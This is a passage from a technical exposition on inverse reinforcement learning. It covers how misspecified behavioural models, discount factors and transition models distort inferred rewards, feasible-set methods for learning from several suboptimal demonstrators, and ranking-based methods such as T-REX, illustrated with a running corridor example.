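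## How far a small error can still move the inferred reward

Under the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models, one wrong action no longer rules out the true reward. But both models only approximate how people behave, and Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even an arbitrarily small error in the behavioral model may produce a large error in the inferred reward. Their conclusion depends on how they measure the distance between two rewards and on which rewards they consider possible.

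### Comparing rewards by how they rank policies

The Euclidean distance between two rewards, the square root of the summed squared differences, does not measure how differently they rank policies. In the corridor, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 100) are 99 apart but rank all policies in the same order, while (0, 0, 0.01) and (0, 0, −0.01) are only 0.02 apart and rank them in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate instead use a measure called a STARC metric, which works in three steps:

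1. Strip out whatever can't affect the ranking of policies. This covers potential shaping and any change in how a reward varies with the next state that leaves its expected value the same. Of all the rewards that differ only in these ways, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide that reward by its length, unless the length is zero.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

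The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. A trivial reward is 0.5 away from every non-trivial one.

This distance also limits how much a learner can lose by switching to a policy that scores at least as high as its old one under the inferred reward. The loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such switches, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance, so a large distance always means that a large loss is possible.

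The table shows both measures for the rewards that Ng and Russell's linear program returned for the corridor, where the true reward is (0, 0, 1).

| Error in the record | Inferred reward | Euclidean distance | Ranking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| State 3 | (−1, 1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| State 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| State 1 | (0.8, −1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.52 |

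The zero reward is useless, but it looks like the best of the four under Euclidean distance. Under ranking distance, the reward inferred from the error in state 1 is slightly worse than no information.

### When a model tolerates small errors

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that gives one policy for each reward. The observer assumes one model, but the demonstrator may follow another. The observer sees the demonstrator's complete policy, as if it had unlimited data, and picks a reward for which the assumed model predicts that policy. The assumed model is robust, up to an error ε, if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. This bound must also hold when the demonstrator follows the assumed model exactly, and the assumed model must be able to predict every policy the demonstrator might produce.

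Assuming a perfect demonstrator doesn't identify the reward, even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Always going right in the corridor is optimal under both the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1), which are 0.16 apart, so the observer can't guarantee that the inferred reward is off by less than 0.16.

For other models, Skalse and Abate consider a demonstrator whose policy is always within some small distance δ of the predicted one. They prove in Theorem 2 that a model is robust to all such deviations if and only if rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart.

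To see why this is necessary, suppose rewards A and B are far apart but the model predicts almost the same policy for both. Suppose also that a demonstrator follows the model except that it acts as predicted for B when its reward is A, and vice versa. Its behavior stays close to the model's predictions, yet the observer infers B when the true reward is A. If distant rewards always produce clearly different policies, no demonstrator that stays this close to the model can cause such an error.

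### Opposite rewards with almost the same behaviour

By Theorem 3, no continuous model meets this condition. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward values cause only small changes in the policy, as in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. The theorem also assumes that the possible rewards include every reward of some fixed Euclidean length. Then for any positive distance, however small, there are two rewards with exactly opposite rankings whose policies are within that distance of each other.

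Skalse and Abate explain the reason in an appendix. As any non-trivial reward and its negative shrink towards zero, their rankings remain opposite, but both policies approach the policy for the zero reward. The rewards don't have to be small, because adding the same large shaping term to both increases their size as much as required without changing either ranking.

In the corridor, a constant reward can serve as the shaping term. The rewards (0.99, 0.99, 1.02) and (1.01, 1.01, 0.98) have the same length and opposite rankings. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 2 goes left with these probabilities:

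| State | Under (0.99, 0.99, 1.02) | Under (1.01, 1.01, 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 48.7% | 51.3% |

A demonstrator that prefers state 3 but has an unmodelled habit of going left up to four percentage points too often will therefore seem to prefer avoiding state 3. Even without such a habit, the observer would need about 620 observations of each state before the data typically favoured the right reward by 20 to 1. The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) are much easier to tell apart, because the chance of going left in state 2 is 3.2% under the first and 86% under the second.

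How much this matters depends on what the demonstrator stands to lose. Suppose the true reward is (0.99, 0.99, 1.02). A learner that starts in state 1 and maximises the opposite reward loses 0.24 out of a possible 10.14. By the ranking distance, this is the largest possible error, because 0.24 is the whole gap between the best and worst policies. But the mistake hardly matters if the demonstrator really cares so little about which policy is followed.

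But a demonstrator who behaves almost randomly may still care about the reward. Since β appears only multiplied by the reward, a demonstrator with β = 0.06 and a reward of (0, 0, 1) produces exactly the behaviour in the table's middle column. This demonstrator cares a lot about state 3 but is extremely erratic, and a learner that infers the opposite reward loses all of a possible 8.1. In practice, the theorem is therefore most worrying for demonstrators who behave almost randomly.

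Ruling out such cases restores some robustness. Suppose the observer knows that the reward's length, after step 1 of the STARC calculation removes the trivial part, lies between two positive limits. Rewards that rank policies differently always produce different Boltzmann policies, so within these limits the policies for rewards at least ε apart can't be arbitrarily close, and the model passes the test for some δ. The lower limit excludes near-indifferent demonstrators, and the upper limit excludes near-perfect ones, whose behaviour reveals little beyond the best action. However, δ may be very small, and the observer needs some way of knowing the limits.

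### A slightly wrong discount factor or map

The observer also has to assume a discount factor, which researchers often choose fairly arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4 applies to any model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, which includes all the standard ones. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, such a model can't guarantee an error below 0.5, the distance between a trivial reward and any nontrivial one.

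Their example is an agent that can go from A to C directly or by way of B. Adding 90 to the reward for moving from A to B and subtracting 100 from the reward for moving from B to C doesn't change behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9, because the value of the detour changes by 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. At 0.89, the detour gains 1. If both amounts are a thousand times larger, the detour still gains nothing at 0.9 but gains 1,000 at 0.89, enough to outweigh almost any other consideration. If the signs of these larger amounts are reversed, the detour loses 1,000 at 0.89.

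Guessing the demonstrator's discount factor correctly would solve only part of this problem, because the inferred reward can still fail if the learner's discount factor is slightly different.

Theorem 5 gives the same result for a wrong transition model, even if it is wrong about only one action in one state. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a grid on which the demonstrator slips, so that choosing "right" leads straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. With matching values for moves to the left, the two rewards produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. But an observer who thinks the grid isn't slippery considers only straight moves, for which the two rewards are opposites.

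This example works only if the reward depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, a wrong map can still cause errors through potential shaping, because an action's average shaping term depends on where the action leads.

All these constructions work only if we can choose unusual rewards. If rewards in the corridor depend only on the state, the only possible shaping terms are constants. Suppose the true reward is (0, 0, 1) and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a discount factor of 0.88, while the observer assumes 0.9. With unlimited data, the observer infers (0.02, 0, 0.98), which is only 0.006 from the true reward by ranking distance.

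### Why a wrong confidence parameter does no harm

A wrong β, however, does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies. Skalse and Abate (2023) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer using the Boltzmann model infers a reward that ranks all policies exactly as the true one does if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with any β, even one that varies with the reward. For example, an observer who assumes twice the true β infers a reward half as large. A wrong value for the corresponding parameter in the maximum causal entropy model also preserves the ranking.

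This is consistent with the previous section, where a constant reward fit better than (0, 0, 1) when the observer assumed β = 20, because that comparison held the size of the reward fixed. If the observer could also shrink the reward, (0, 0, 0.1) with β = 20 would fit exactly as well as (0, 0, 1) with β = 2.

No other kind of error leaves the full ranking intact for every possible reward. But if the observer only needs a reward with the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for many more kinds of error, as long as the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and its most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. A demonstrator that slips 10% of the time meets this condition, however much reward each slip loses, but the short-sighted demonstrator that always stays in state 1 doesn't.

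By the same standard, a method that assumes a perfect demonstrator has no tolerance for error. Replacing Ng and Russell's constraints with a probabilistic model therefore does protect against the demonstrator's errors, as long as they don't change which action is most common.

### The case for stability

Hong and colleagues also began with a negative result but reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their example, a demonstrator chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines whether high or low numbers earn more. The demonstrator behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but when the parameter is close to 0, it greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. An observer who sees the demonstrator choose 1 then infers a parameter near 1, the worst possible error. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the demonstrator's bias has to fall on precisely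 the recorded actions.

They then prove that, under two assumptions,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

D measures how much the demonstrator's policy differs from the model's. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over only the states the demonstrator visits, so the model's errors in other states don't affect D. The number c measures how sharply action probabilities respond to the reward parameters.

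The first assumption is that exactly one reward fits the data best. The second is strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability in every state to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, once an action starts becoming less likely as a parameter rises, raising the parameter further can't make it more likely again.

Hong and colleagues give a counterexample to the curvature condition on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is the best choice when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Read literally, the condition also fails in any state where the unknown reward does not affect behaviour, such as the lava squares in their experiments, where the agent is stuck whatever it does. Their proof needs the curvature only on average over the data, so this gap may be fixable.

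They also bound D for particular biases. If the demonstrator's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, then with k actions and rewards no larger than Rmax,

D ≤ 2k Rmax |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

For the corridor with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.88, the formula gives 6.7, while the actual divergence is below 0.001. The formula is useful because it shows that the divergence must approach zero as the discount factors converge. This result seems to contradict Theorem 4.

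Both results are correct. Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which excludes the shaping terms on which Theorem 4 relies. They also measure error by Euclidean distance, which puts the rewards (0.99, 0.99, 1.02) and (1.01, 1.01, 0.98) about 0.05 apart. Mistaking one for the other is a small error by that measure but the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments can turn a small disagreement between rewards into a large loss, so their bound doesn't cover how well a learner will perform in a new environment.

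Their experiments don't settle the dispute either. On the grids, the unknown goal value lay between 1 and 4. No two values in that range rank all policies in opposite orders, so these tests couldn't produce the reversals in Theorem 3. They are better evidence that a narrow set of possible rewards protects the observer. In the random environments of Chan and colleagues, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the biases themselves.

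### What restricting the rewards would buy

Skalse and Abate accept that their definition is strict, since one pair of contrived rewards is enough to make a model fail. They suggest limiting the analysis to a set of likely rewards, such as sparse ones. The inferred reward is then close to the true one with at least 95% probability if the set contains the true reward with 95% probability, the model is robust within the set, and the algorithm returns a reward from the set whenever one fits. In the extreme case where only one transition earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, so misspecifying it does no harm. This approach risks excluding the true reward from the chosen set.

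Protecting against the worst case requires some restriction on the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* gives an example in which, without a limit on the size of the rewards, every policy has an infinite worst-case loss, so comparing worst-case losses gives no basis for choosing a policy.

Villin and colleagues give a recent positive result of this kind. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with limits on the weights and features, and that the demonstrator randomises according to the maximum causal entropy model. If the demonstrator departs from that model, their bound on the learner's loss gains a term proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality. More demonstrations can't remove this term, but a small departure adds only a small loss. The result is compatible with Theorem 3 because they measure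 the loss itself, not its share of the gap between the best and worst policies, so confusing two nearly trivial rewards causes little loss.

The guarantee is weaker for near-perfect demonstrators, because its constants grow as the demonstrator becomes less random. A wrong confidence parameter also adds to the error here, because the learner randomises too, so the size of the reward affects its behaviour.

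*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also gives error bounds, but they apply only if the demonstrator fits the maximum entropy model. Otherwise, the method still infers a well-defined reward, but it may not be the demonstrator's.

Inferred preferences can be reversed even when the rewards aren't contrived. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines observers who are wrong about which options a person had. A shopper who can't judge a cheaper package may choose the flashy one, and a robot that doesn't realise this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot thinks were available, so the robot shifts its beliefs towards the opposite reward. Some mistakes about the options do much less harm than others, so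 an observer who is unsure may be able to choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

### Learning the behavioural model as well

An observer who doesn't trust any fixed model of how the demonstrator makes decisions could try to infer that model along with the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't determine both. A demonstrator that always goes right in the corridor might be a perfect planner that wants to reach state 3, or it might want to avoid state 3 and always choose the worst available action. Both explanations fit the record equally well, but they assign the demonstrator opposite rewards.

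Preferring the simplest explanation of the policy doesn't help. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy's shortest description. Perfect planning with the 0/−1 reward from earlier adds only a few words to that description. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases would probably be longer, so choosing the simplest explanation would tend to exclude it.

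Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, using demonstrations from several similar tasks. Skalse reports that the attempt ran into serious practical difficulties. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that a bias is difficult to learn this way without prior knowledge of it.

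## Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

An observer who can't learn a demonstrator's biases from its behaviour may still know something about how good that behaviour is. For example, a racing team has laps from professionals, test drivers and juniors, and knows roughly how much slower each group is. This information can replace the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. The observer then only needs to know how much time the errors lose, which of two laps was better, or which laps ended in a crash, and doesn't have to model how a driver goes wrong.

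### One optimal demonstrator and some worse ones

The racing example comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024). The observer has one demonstrator known to be optimal and several others, each with a known bound ξ on how much less it earns than the optimal one from any starting state. A reward is feasible if, under it, the demonstrator known to be optimal is in fact optimal and each of the others stays within its bound.

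They illustrate this with two states. In the first state, an agent chooses between actions A1 and A2, and afterwards it is in the second state, where both demonstrators do the same thing. The optimal demonstrator takes A1, which shows only that A1 earns at least as much as A2. The weaker demonstrator takes A2. Since that choice loses at most ξ, the observer also learns that

R(A1) − R(A2) ≤ ξ.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is 0.2. Half of all possible pairs of rewards for A1 and A2 are consistent with the optimal demonstrator's behavior, and adding the weaker demonstrator reduces this to 18%. The weaker demonstrator adds no information about the reward in the second state, because both demonstrators behave identically there. If it also took A1, it would add no information about any reward.

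The general result uses the penalties C(s,a) from the formula for the feasible reward set, which say how much value each action loses. A perfect demonstrator shows only that they are zero or more. Each weaker demonstrator i adds an upper limit for every starting state s′:

Σ_s N_i(s′,s) Σ_a π_i(a|s) C(s,a) ≤ ξ_i.

N_i(s′,s) is the discounted number of visits demonstrator i makes to s when it starts in s′, and the second sum covers only actions the optimal demonstrator never takes. The left-hand side is the total value demonstrator i loses through its mistakes, so the constraint limits only the loss from mistakes the demonstrator actually makes. The constraint is most informative when the demonstrator acts very differently from the optimal one but still earns nearly as much reward.

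In the corridor, suppose a second demonstrator goes left on 10% of its visits to state 2. Starting there, it makes 1.09 discounted visits to the state and 0.109 discounted moves left. If the observer knows that this demonstrator loses at most 0.19, going left once can lose at most 0.19/0.109 ≈ 1.75. The true loss is 1.71. With only the optimal demonstrator and rewards between −1 and 1, the observer could not have ruled out a loss as high as 3.42. The new limit therefore excludes (−1, −1, 1), which Ng and Russell's program returned at λ = 0 and which doubles every difference between the true rewards. The observer can learn something about the scale of the rewards from a bound in units of reward, but not from an optimal demonstrator.

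Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller feasible set takes at least as much data as estimating the ordinary one, and more when a weaker demonstrator rarely takes some of its actions. The limit on a penalty is calculated by dividing ξ by the probability of the action, so a small error in a small probability changes the limit a lot. Sampling every state and action equally often is close to the best possible strategy when the bounds ξ are small enough, which is also when the weaker demonstrators are most useful.

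### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

In 2026, Kim and colleagues dropped the optimal demonstrator. Each of their demonstrators k comes with an occupancy d_k and a declared bound ε_k on its suboptimality, measured from the actual starting states. A reward belongs to the feasible set if there are numbers V(s), one per state, such that

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s)V(s) − Σ d_k(s,a)R(s,a) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k,

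V(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) for every state and action,

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The second line forces V to be at least the best achievable value in every state. The first line then says that the best possible return, multiplied by 1 − γ, exceeds demonstrator k's return by no more than ε_k. Everything is linear in R and V, so a linear program can search the set.

A reward has to satisfy a separate inequality for each demonstrator, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible rewards but never enlarge it.

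For example, suppose half of all runs in the corridor start in state 1 and half in state 3. Demonstrator A never leaves state 1 but otherwise goes right. Demonstrator B goes right in states 1 and 2 but can't stay in state 3, so it moves back and forth between states 2 and 3. Under the true reward, the returns multiplied by 1 − γ are 0.905 for the best policy, 0.5 for A and 0.476 for B. Suppose the observer knows the exact shortfalls, 0.405 for A and 0.429 for B. To fix the scale, let the rewards be non-negative and sum to one over the three states.

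| Candidate reward | A's shortfall (limit 0.405) | B's shortfall (limit 0.429) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.405 | 0.429 | Kept |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.405 | 0.855 | B excludes it |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.474 | 0 | A excludes it |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.225 | 0.213 | Kept |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 | 0 | Kept |

Demonstrator A's behaviour fits a preference for state 1 as well as it fits the true reward, and demonstrator B's fits a preference for state 2 better than it fits the true reward. But each demonstrator's behaviour rules out the wrong reward that the other's allows.

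A new demonstrator narrows the set exactly when some reward still in it would make that demonstrator more suboptimal than its declared bound. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. If earlier demonstrators visited n state-action pairs and the new one spends a share α of its time on other pairs, the set shrinks when the new demonstrator's bound is below α/n. This is because all the earlier demonstrators are optimal under a reward of 1/n on each of those n pairs and zero elsewhere, but the new one loses α/n. With n = 50 and α = 20%, the bound must be below 0.004 to meet this condition. That is demanding, partly because rewards that sum to one over all pairs are small on average.

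### How much of the true set the data recover

The ideal result is the feasible set that an optimal demonstrator would have produced. Kim and colleagues measure the distance from it as the furthest that the truly best behaviour, with occupancy d*, could fall short of optimal under any remaining reward. In the corridor with A and B, this gap is at least 0.43, because going right everywhere falls that far short under the reward (0.5, 0.5, 0).

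They give two guarantees, both of which assume that the declared bounds don't exclude any reward the observer wants to keep. One relies on near-optimal data:

gap ≤ the smallest value of ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε over all mixtures of demonstrators.

A mixture's occupancy d and bound ε are the weighted averages of its members' occupancies and bounds. The proof takes two steps. First, returns are linear in occupancies, so the mixture is at most ε suboptimal under any remaining reward. Second, no reward exceeds 1, so moving from d to d* changes the return by at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies.

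Suppose a third demonstrator joins A and B, and it always goes right except on 10% of its visits to state 2, when it slips left. Its occupancy differs from the optimal one by 0.019 and its shortfall is 0.008, so the gap falls to at most 0.027, and (0.5, 0.5, 0) is no longer feasible. Mixing can bring the occupancy closer to the optimal one, but it can't make the average bound smaller than the smallest individual bound. This guarantee is therefore useful only if at least one demonstrator is nearly optimal.

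The other guarantee requires no near-optimal demonstrator. It says the gap is at most δ if, for every reward R̃ under which the best behaviour is more than δ suboptimal, there is a demonstrator k and a reference reward R′ that makes the best behaviour optimal, such that

- the best behaviour's lead over demonstrator k is larger under R̃ than under R′;
- demonstrator k's suboptimality under R′ is at most ε_k, and no more than δ below it.

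Under R′, demonstrator k's suboptimality is then already close to its limit, ε_k. Moving to R̃ increases it by more than δ, because even the best behaviour is now that far from optimal, and the larger lead widens the gap further. Demonstrator k's suboptimality therefore exceeds ε_k, so its constraint excludes R̃.

Kim and colleagues call this a requirement for sufficient coverage, but covering every correct action is not enough. Between them, A and B take every correct action in the corridor, and their declared bounds are exact, yet (0.5, 0.5, 0) is not ruled out. The demonstrators also have to fail in ways that rule out every seriously wrong reward, and the bounds have to be nearly tight. The paper proves that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough, but doesn't give the number.

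Even full recovery only gives the observer what a single perfect demonstrator would have given, constant rewards included.

### Choosing one reward

Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrators with a baseline policy that is clearly worse, such as choosing actions at random. They select the feasible reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and the baseline's return. A constant reward makes this gap zero, so it is selected only if no feasible reward gives a positive gap.

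In the corridor, a random policy has occupancies of 0.345, 0.310 and 0.345 in the three states. With A alone, the rule doesn't distinguish between states 1 and 3. With B alone, it returns (0, 1, 0), which is wrong. With both, it returns the true reward, (0, 0, 1), although neither demonstrator earns much more than half what the best policy earns. However, the rule would return the same reward from these two demonstrators without their bounds, so the correct result is due more to the baseline than to the constraints.

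Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the rule earlier for a single demonstrator, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*. Their program allowed the demonstrator a small shortfall and maximised its lead over a random policy. A large allowance admits rewards that explain the behaviour badly, while a very small one may leave little besides trivial rewards. In tests on random problems with 10 states and two actions, the smaller of two allowances worked better. Adding people's comparisons of trajectories, each as one more linear constraint, improved the results further.

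The 2026 paper also offers a penalty for state-action pairs that no demonstrator visits. For those pairs, it tightens the inequality on V to

V(s) − R(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) ≥ δ.

Any policy that spends a share m of its time on unvisited state-action pairs is then suboptimal by at least δm − ε, where ε is the smallest declared bound. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, a policy that spends half its time on these pairs is suboptimal by at least 0.05. If it spends less than a quarter of its time on them, δm − ε is negative, so the guarantee doesn't show that the policy is suboptimal.

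If the demonstrators all missed the same shortcut, though, the penalty can exclude the true reward. When δ times the share of time the best policy spends on unvisited pairs exceeds ε, the set contains no reward that makes that policy optimal.

Another way to choose a reward is to average the whole feasible set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* does this for one demonstrator with a known behavioural model. As in Bayesian IRL, the learner then plans with that average. The average depends on how one bounds the set. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1, as Bayesian IRL often does, can make some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. The paper instead limits the values and penalties, which treats all policies in the original environment equally.

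For an optimal demonstrator, the average reward, or centroid, can be rescaled so that in each visited state it is 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for every other action. In unvisited states, the paper's algorithm gives each of the k actions a reward of 1/k. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator that can reach every state, the centroid is ln π(a|s).

With demonstrations from state 2 of the corridor, the centroid rewards going right in states 2 and 3 and gives both actions in state 1 a reward of 0.5. A learner that starts in state 1 can stay for a total of 5 or leave for 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, so it leaves. Under many individual rewards in the feasible set, it would have stayed. The centroid leads a learner back to states where it can copy the demonstrator. In the paper's tests on 10 × 10 grids with reversed controls, the learner largely repeated the demonstrated actions.

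But in visited states the centroid is the earlier 0/−1 reward with 1 added, so it rewards recorded mistakes too. The centroid determines which reward to use when the demonstrator is reliable, while the bounds of Kim and colleagues let the observer distrust some of the behaviour.

### Tests with complementary demonstrators

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that each carry an agent from one square to another. A demonstrator that doesn't know about a portal behaves as if it weren't there. In one series, demonstrator k knew k portals, so the last demonstrator was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and the results are averages over 20 random maps.

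| Demonstrators | Method | Suboptimality with 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, no demonstrator is better than the others. At every portal, 19 of the 20 walk past because they don't know about it. Maximum entropy IRL fits what most of them do, so adding demonstrators hardly improves it. The feasible-set method can treat those 19 as mistaken if their bounds allow it.

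The score measures how suboptimal the truly best policy is under the inferred reward, so a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero. The figures are still meaningful because the selection rule discourages such rewards. Every demonstrator had the same declared bound, 0.1, so this test doesn't show how much accurate individual bounds would help.

Their other experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that take a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. After training on 2,000 problems with the feasible-set method, the model scored the correct chain higher than one with a single wrong tool name 70.2% of the time on average. With maximum entropy, the rate was 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. The feasible-set rate rose from 63.7% with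 one demonstrator to 75.2% with five.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the declared bounds. The baseline in this experiment wrote the placeholder at every step, so subtracting it from the demonstrations leaves exactly the calls that some demonstrator got right. Maximum entropy IRL had no such baseline. The experiment also used a favourable case in which the demonstrators covered each other's gaps, whereas five people who learned arithmetic from the same bad textbook would all have the same gaps.

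### When the declared bounds are wrong

A bound that is too loose does no damage beyond excluding less. At the loosest value, 1, a demonstrator imposes no constraint.

A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward. If the observer declares 0.3 for demonstrator B instead of 0.429, the true reward (0, 0, 1) is no longer feasible, and the selection rule returns (0, 0.15, 0.85). A learner using that reward still goes right everywhere, so an error of this size is harmless here. If the observer declares both A and B optimal, only the constant reward remains feasible; one wrong action in state 2 had the same effect in Ng and Russell's program.

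The observer gets no warning of this, because the constant reward satisfies every possible bound. The feasible set is therefore never empty, and a linear program always returns a reward.

When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them. The observer starts with loose bounds and gradually tightens them, checking how well the result performs on held-out tasks and how badly it violates the constraints. This requires an independent measure of performance, which can be as simple as whether the robot arrived. Without one, the observer can't tell a well-chosen bound from one that has ruled out the correct answer. The paper leaves better ways of setting the bounds to future work.

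The bounds are also awkward to state because they refer to a still-unknown reward, scaled so that all the rewards add up to one. A racing team may know that a junior driver is two seconds slower per lap, but to convert that into an ε, the team must judge what else the drivers care about.

### Rankings

It is often easier to say which of two attempts was better than to say how far either was from perfect. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method on this, called T-REX. It takes demonstrations in order from worst to best and fits a neural network that assigns a reward to each observation. If r(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, the model gives the probability that trajectory j is better than trajectory i as

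exp(r(τ_j)) / [exp(r(τ_i)) + exp(r(τ_j))],

and training raises the probability of the rankings it was given. Most of the training uses short clips from pairs of trajectories, so a dozen demonstrations yield thousands of comparisons. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the learned reward.

T-REX uses ranked demonstrations to infer what makes the better ones better, rather than which reward would justify them. It can then extrapolate that trend beyond the best demonstration. A constant reward gives trajectories of equal length the same total reward, so even one ranked pair of such trajectories is evidence against it.

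On eight Atari video games, T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

T-REX's scores don't always show that it learned the game's goal. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted real scores poorly, and the high score came from a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning. In a simulated walking task with a four-legged robot, T-REX did worse than the best demonstration at one of two quality levels.

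T-REX tolerated errors in the rankings fairly well. In a simulated hopping task, its performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to rank Atari videos, between 63% and 88% of the resulting pairs were in the correct order, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games. Ranking a learner's attempts in the order they were made, on the assumption that it improved with practice, also worked in most of the robot tasks.

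D-REX, a 2020 successor, doesn't need anyone to do the ranking. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, adds varying amounts of noise to that policy, and ranks the results. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, later tried to surpass the demonstrator without any rankings by combining imitation with bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations. They report beating the expert on Atari and robot tasks with fewer demonstrations than earlier work. But they also point out that curiosity-driven methods may pursue something the demonstrations don't imply, and an observer learns little about the demonstrator's goal from the learner's curiosity.

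A correct ranking can still lead to the wrong reward. In the corridor, A earns slightly more than B, but its behaviour differs mainly in that it spends half its time in state 1, compared with 5% for B. Among non-negative rewards that sum to one, (1, 0, 0) therefore best explains "A is better than B". The bounds exclude this reward because it would make B far more suboptimal than they allow.

The ranking can also rule out rewards that the bounds allow. Kim and colleagues let the observer add a constraint that one demonstrator beats another by at least some margin. If the observer knows that A beats B by at least 0.02, this constraint removes both the constant reward and (0.5, 0.5, 0). Some nearby rewards, such as (0.55, 0.45, 0), remain.

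### Where likelihood and ranking keep a constant error

Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum entropy and ranking estimators can keep a fixed error even when the paper's first guarantee gives a gap arbitrarily close to zero on the same data. They prove this with one example for each estimator.

The maximum entropy example has a single state and two actions. A good demonstrator nearly always takes the better action and has a declared bound close to zero. Several bad demonstrators always take the worse action. Their declared bound is 1, so the feasible-set method disregards them, but maximum entropy IRL still includes them. If every demonstrator has a confidence parameter of 1, three bad demonstrators are enough to make maximum entropy IRL put all the reward on the worse action. If the good demonstrator's parameter is 10 instead, 38 bad demonstrators are needed.

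In the example, the observer fixes the confidence parameters in advance from the declared bounds, and there can be as many bad demonstrators as the proof requires. The example doesn't directly cover Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, which estimates each demonstrator's precision along with the reward.

The ranking example has three actions. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the middle one, and one always takes the worst. The estimator learns that each of the first three demonstrators is better than the fourth. Two of those three comparisons favour the middle action, so the estimator gives that action all the reward.

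But the example leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middling ones. Adding both would make the same estimator put all the reward on the best action. T-REX normally uses every pair in a ranked list, so the example shows a problem with incomplete comparisons more than with rankings. The feasible-set method also receives more information here, because a declared bound of zero identifies the optimal demonstrator.

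### Labelled failures

The crudest quality label records only whether a demonstration succeeded. Robust methods usually try to filter out failures, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) uses them as evidence. Its method, IRLF, extends maximum causal entropy IRL. The learner still has to match the average feature totals of the successful demonstrations, but the objective also favors differing from the failed ones.

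The reward weight of each feature has two parts. The algorithm adjusts one part until the learner matches the successes. The other part is

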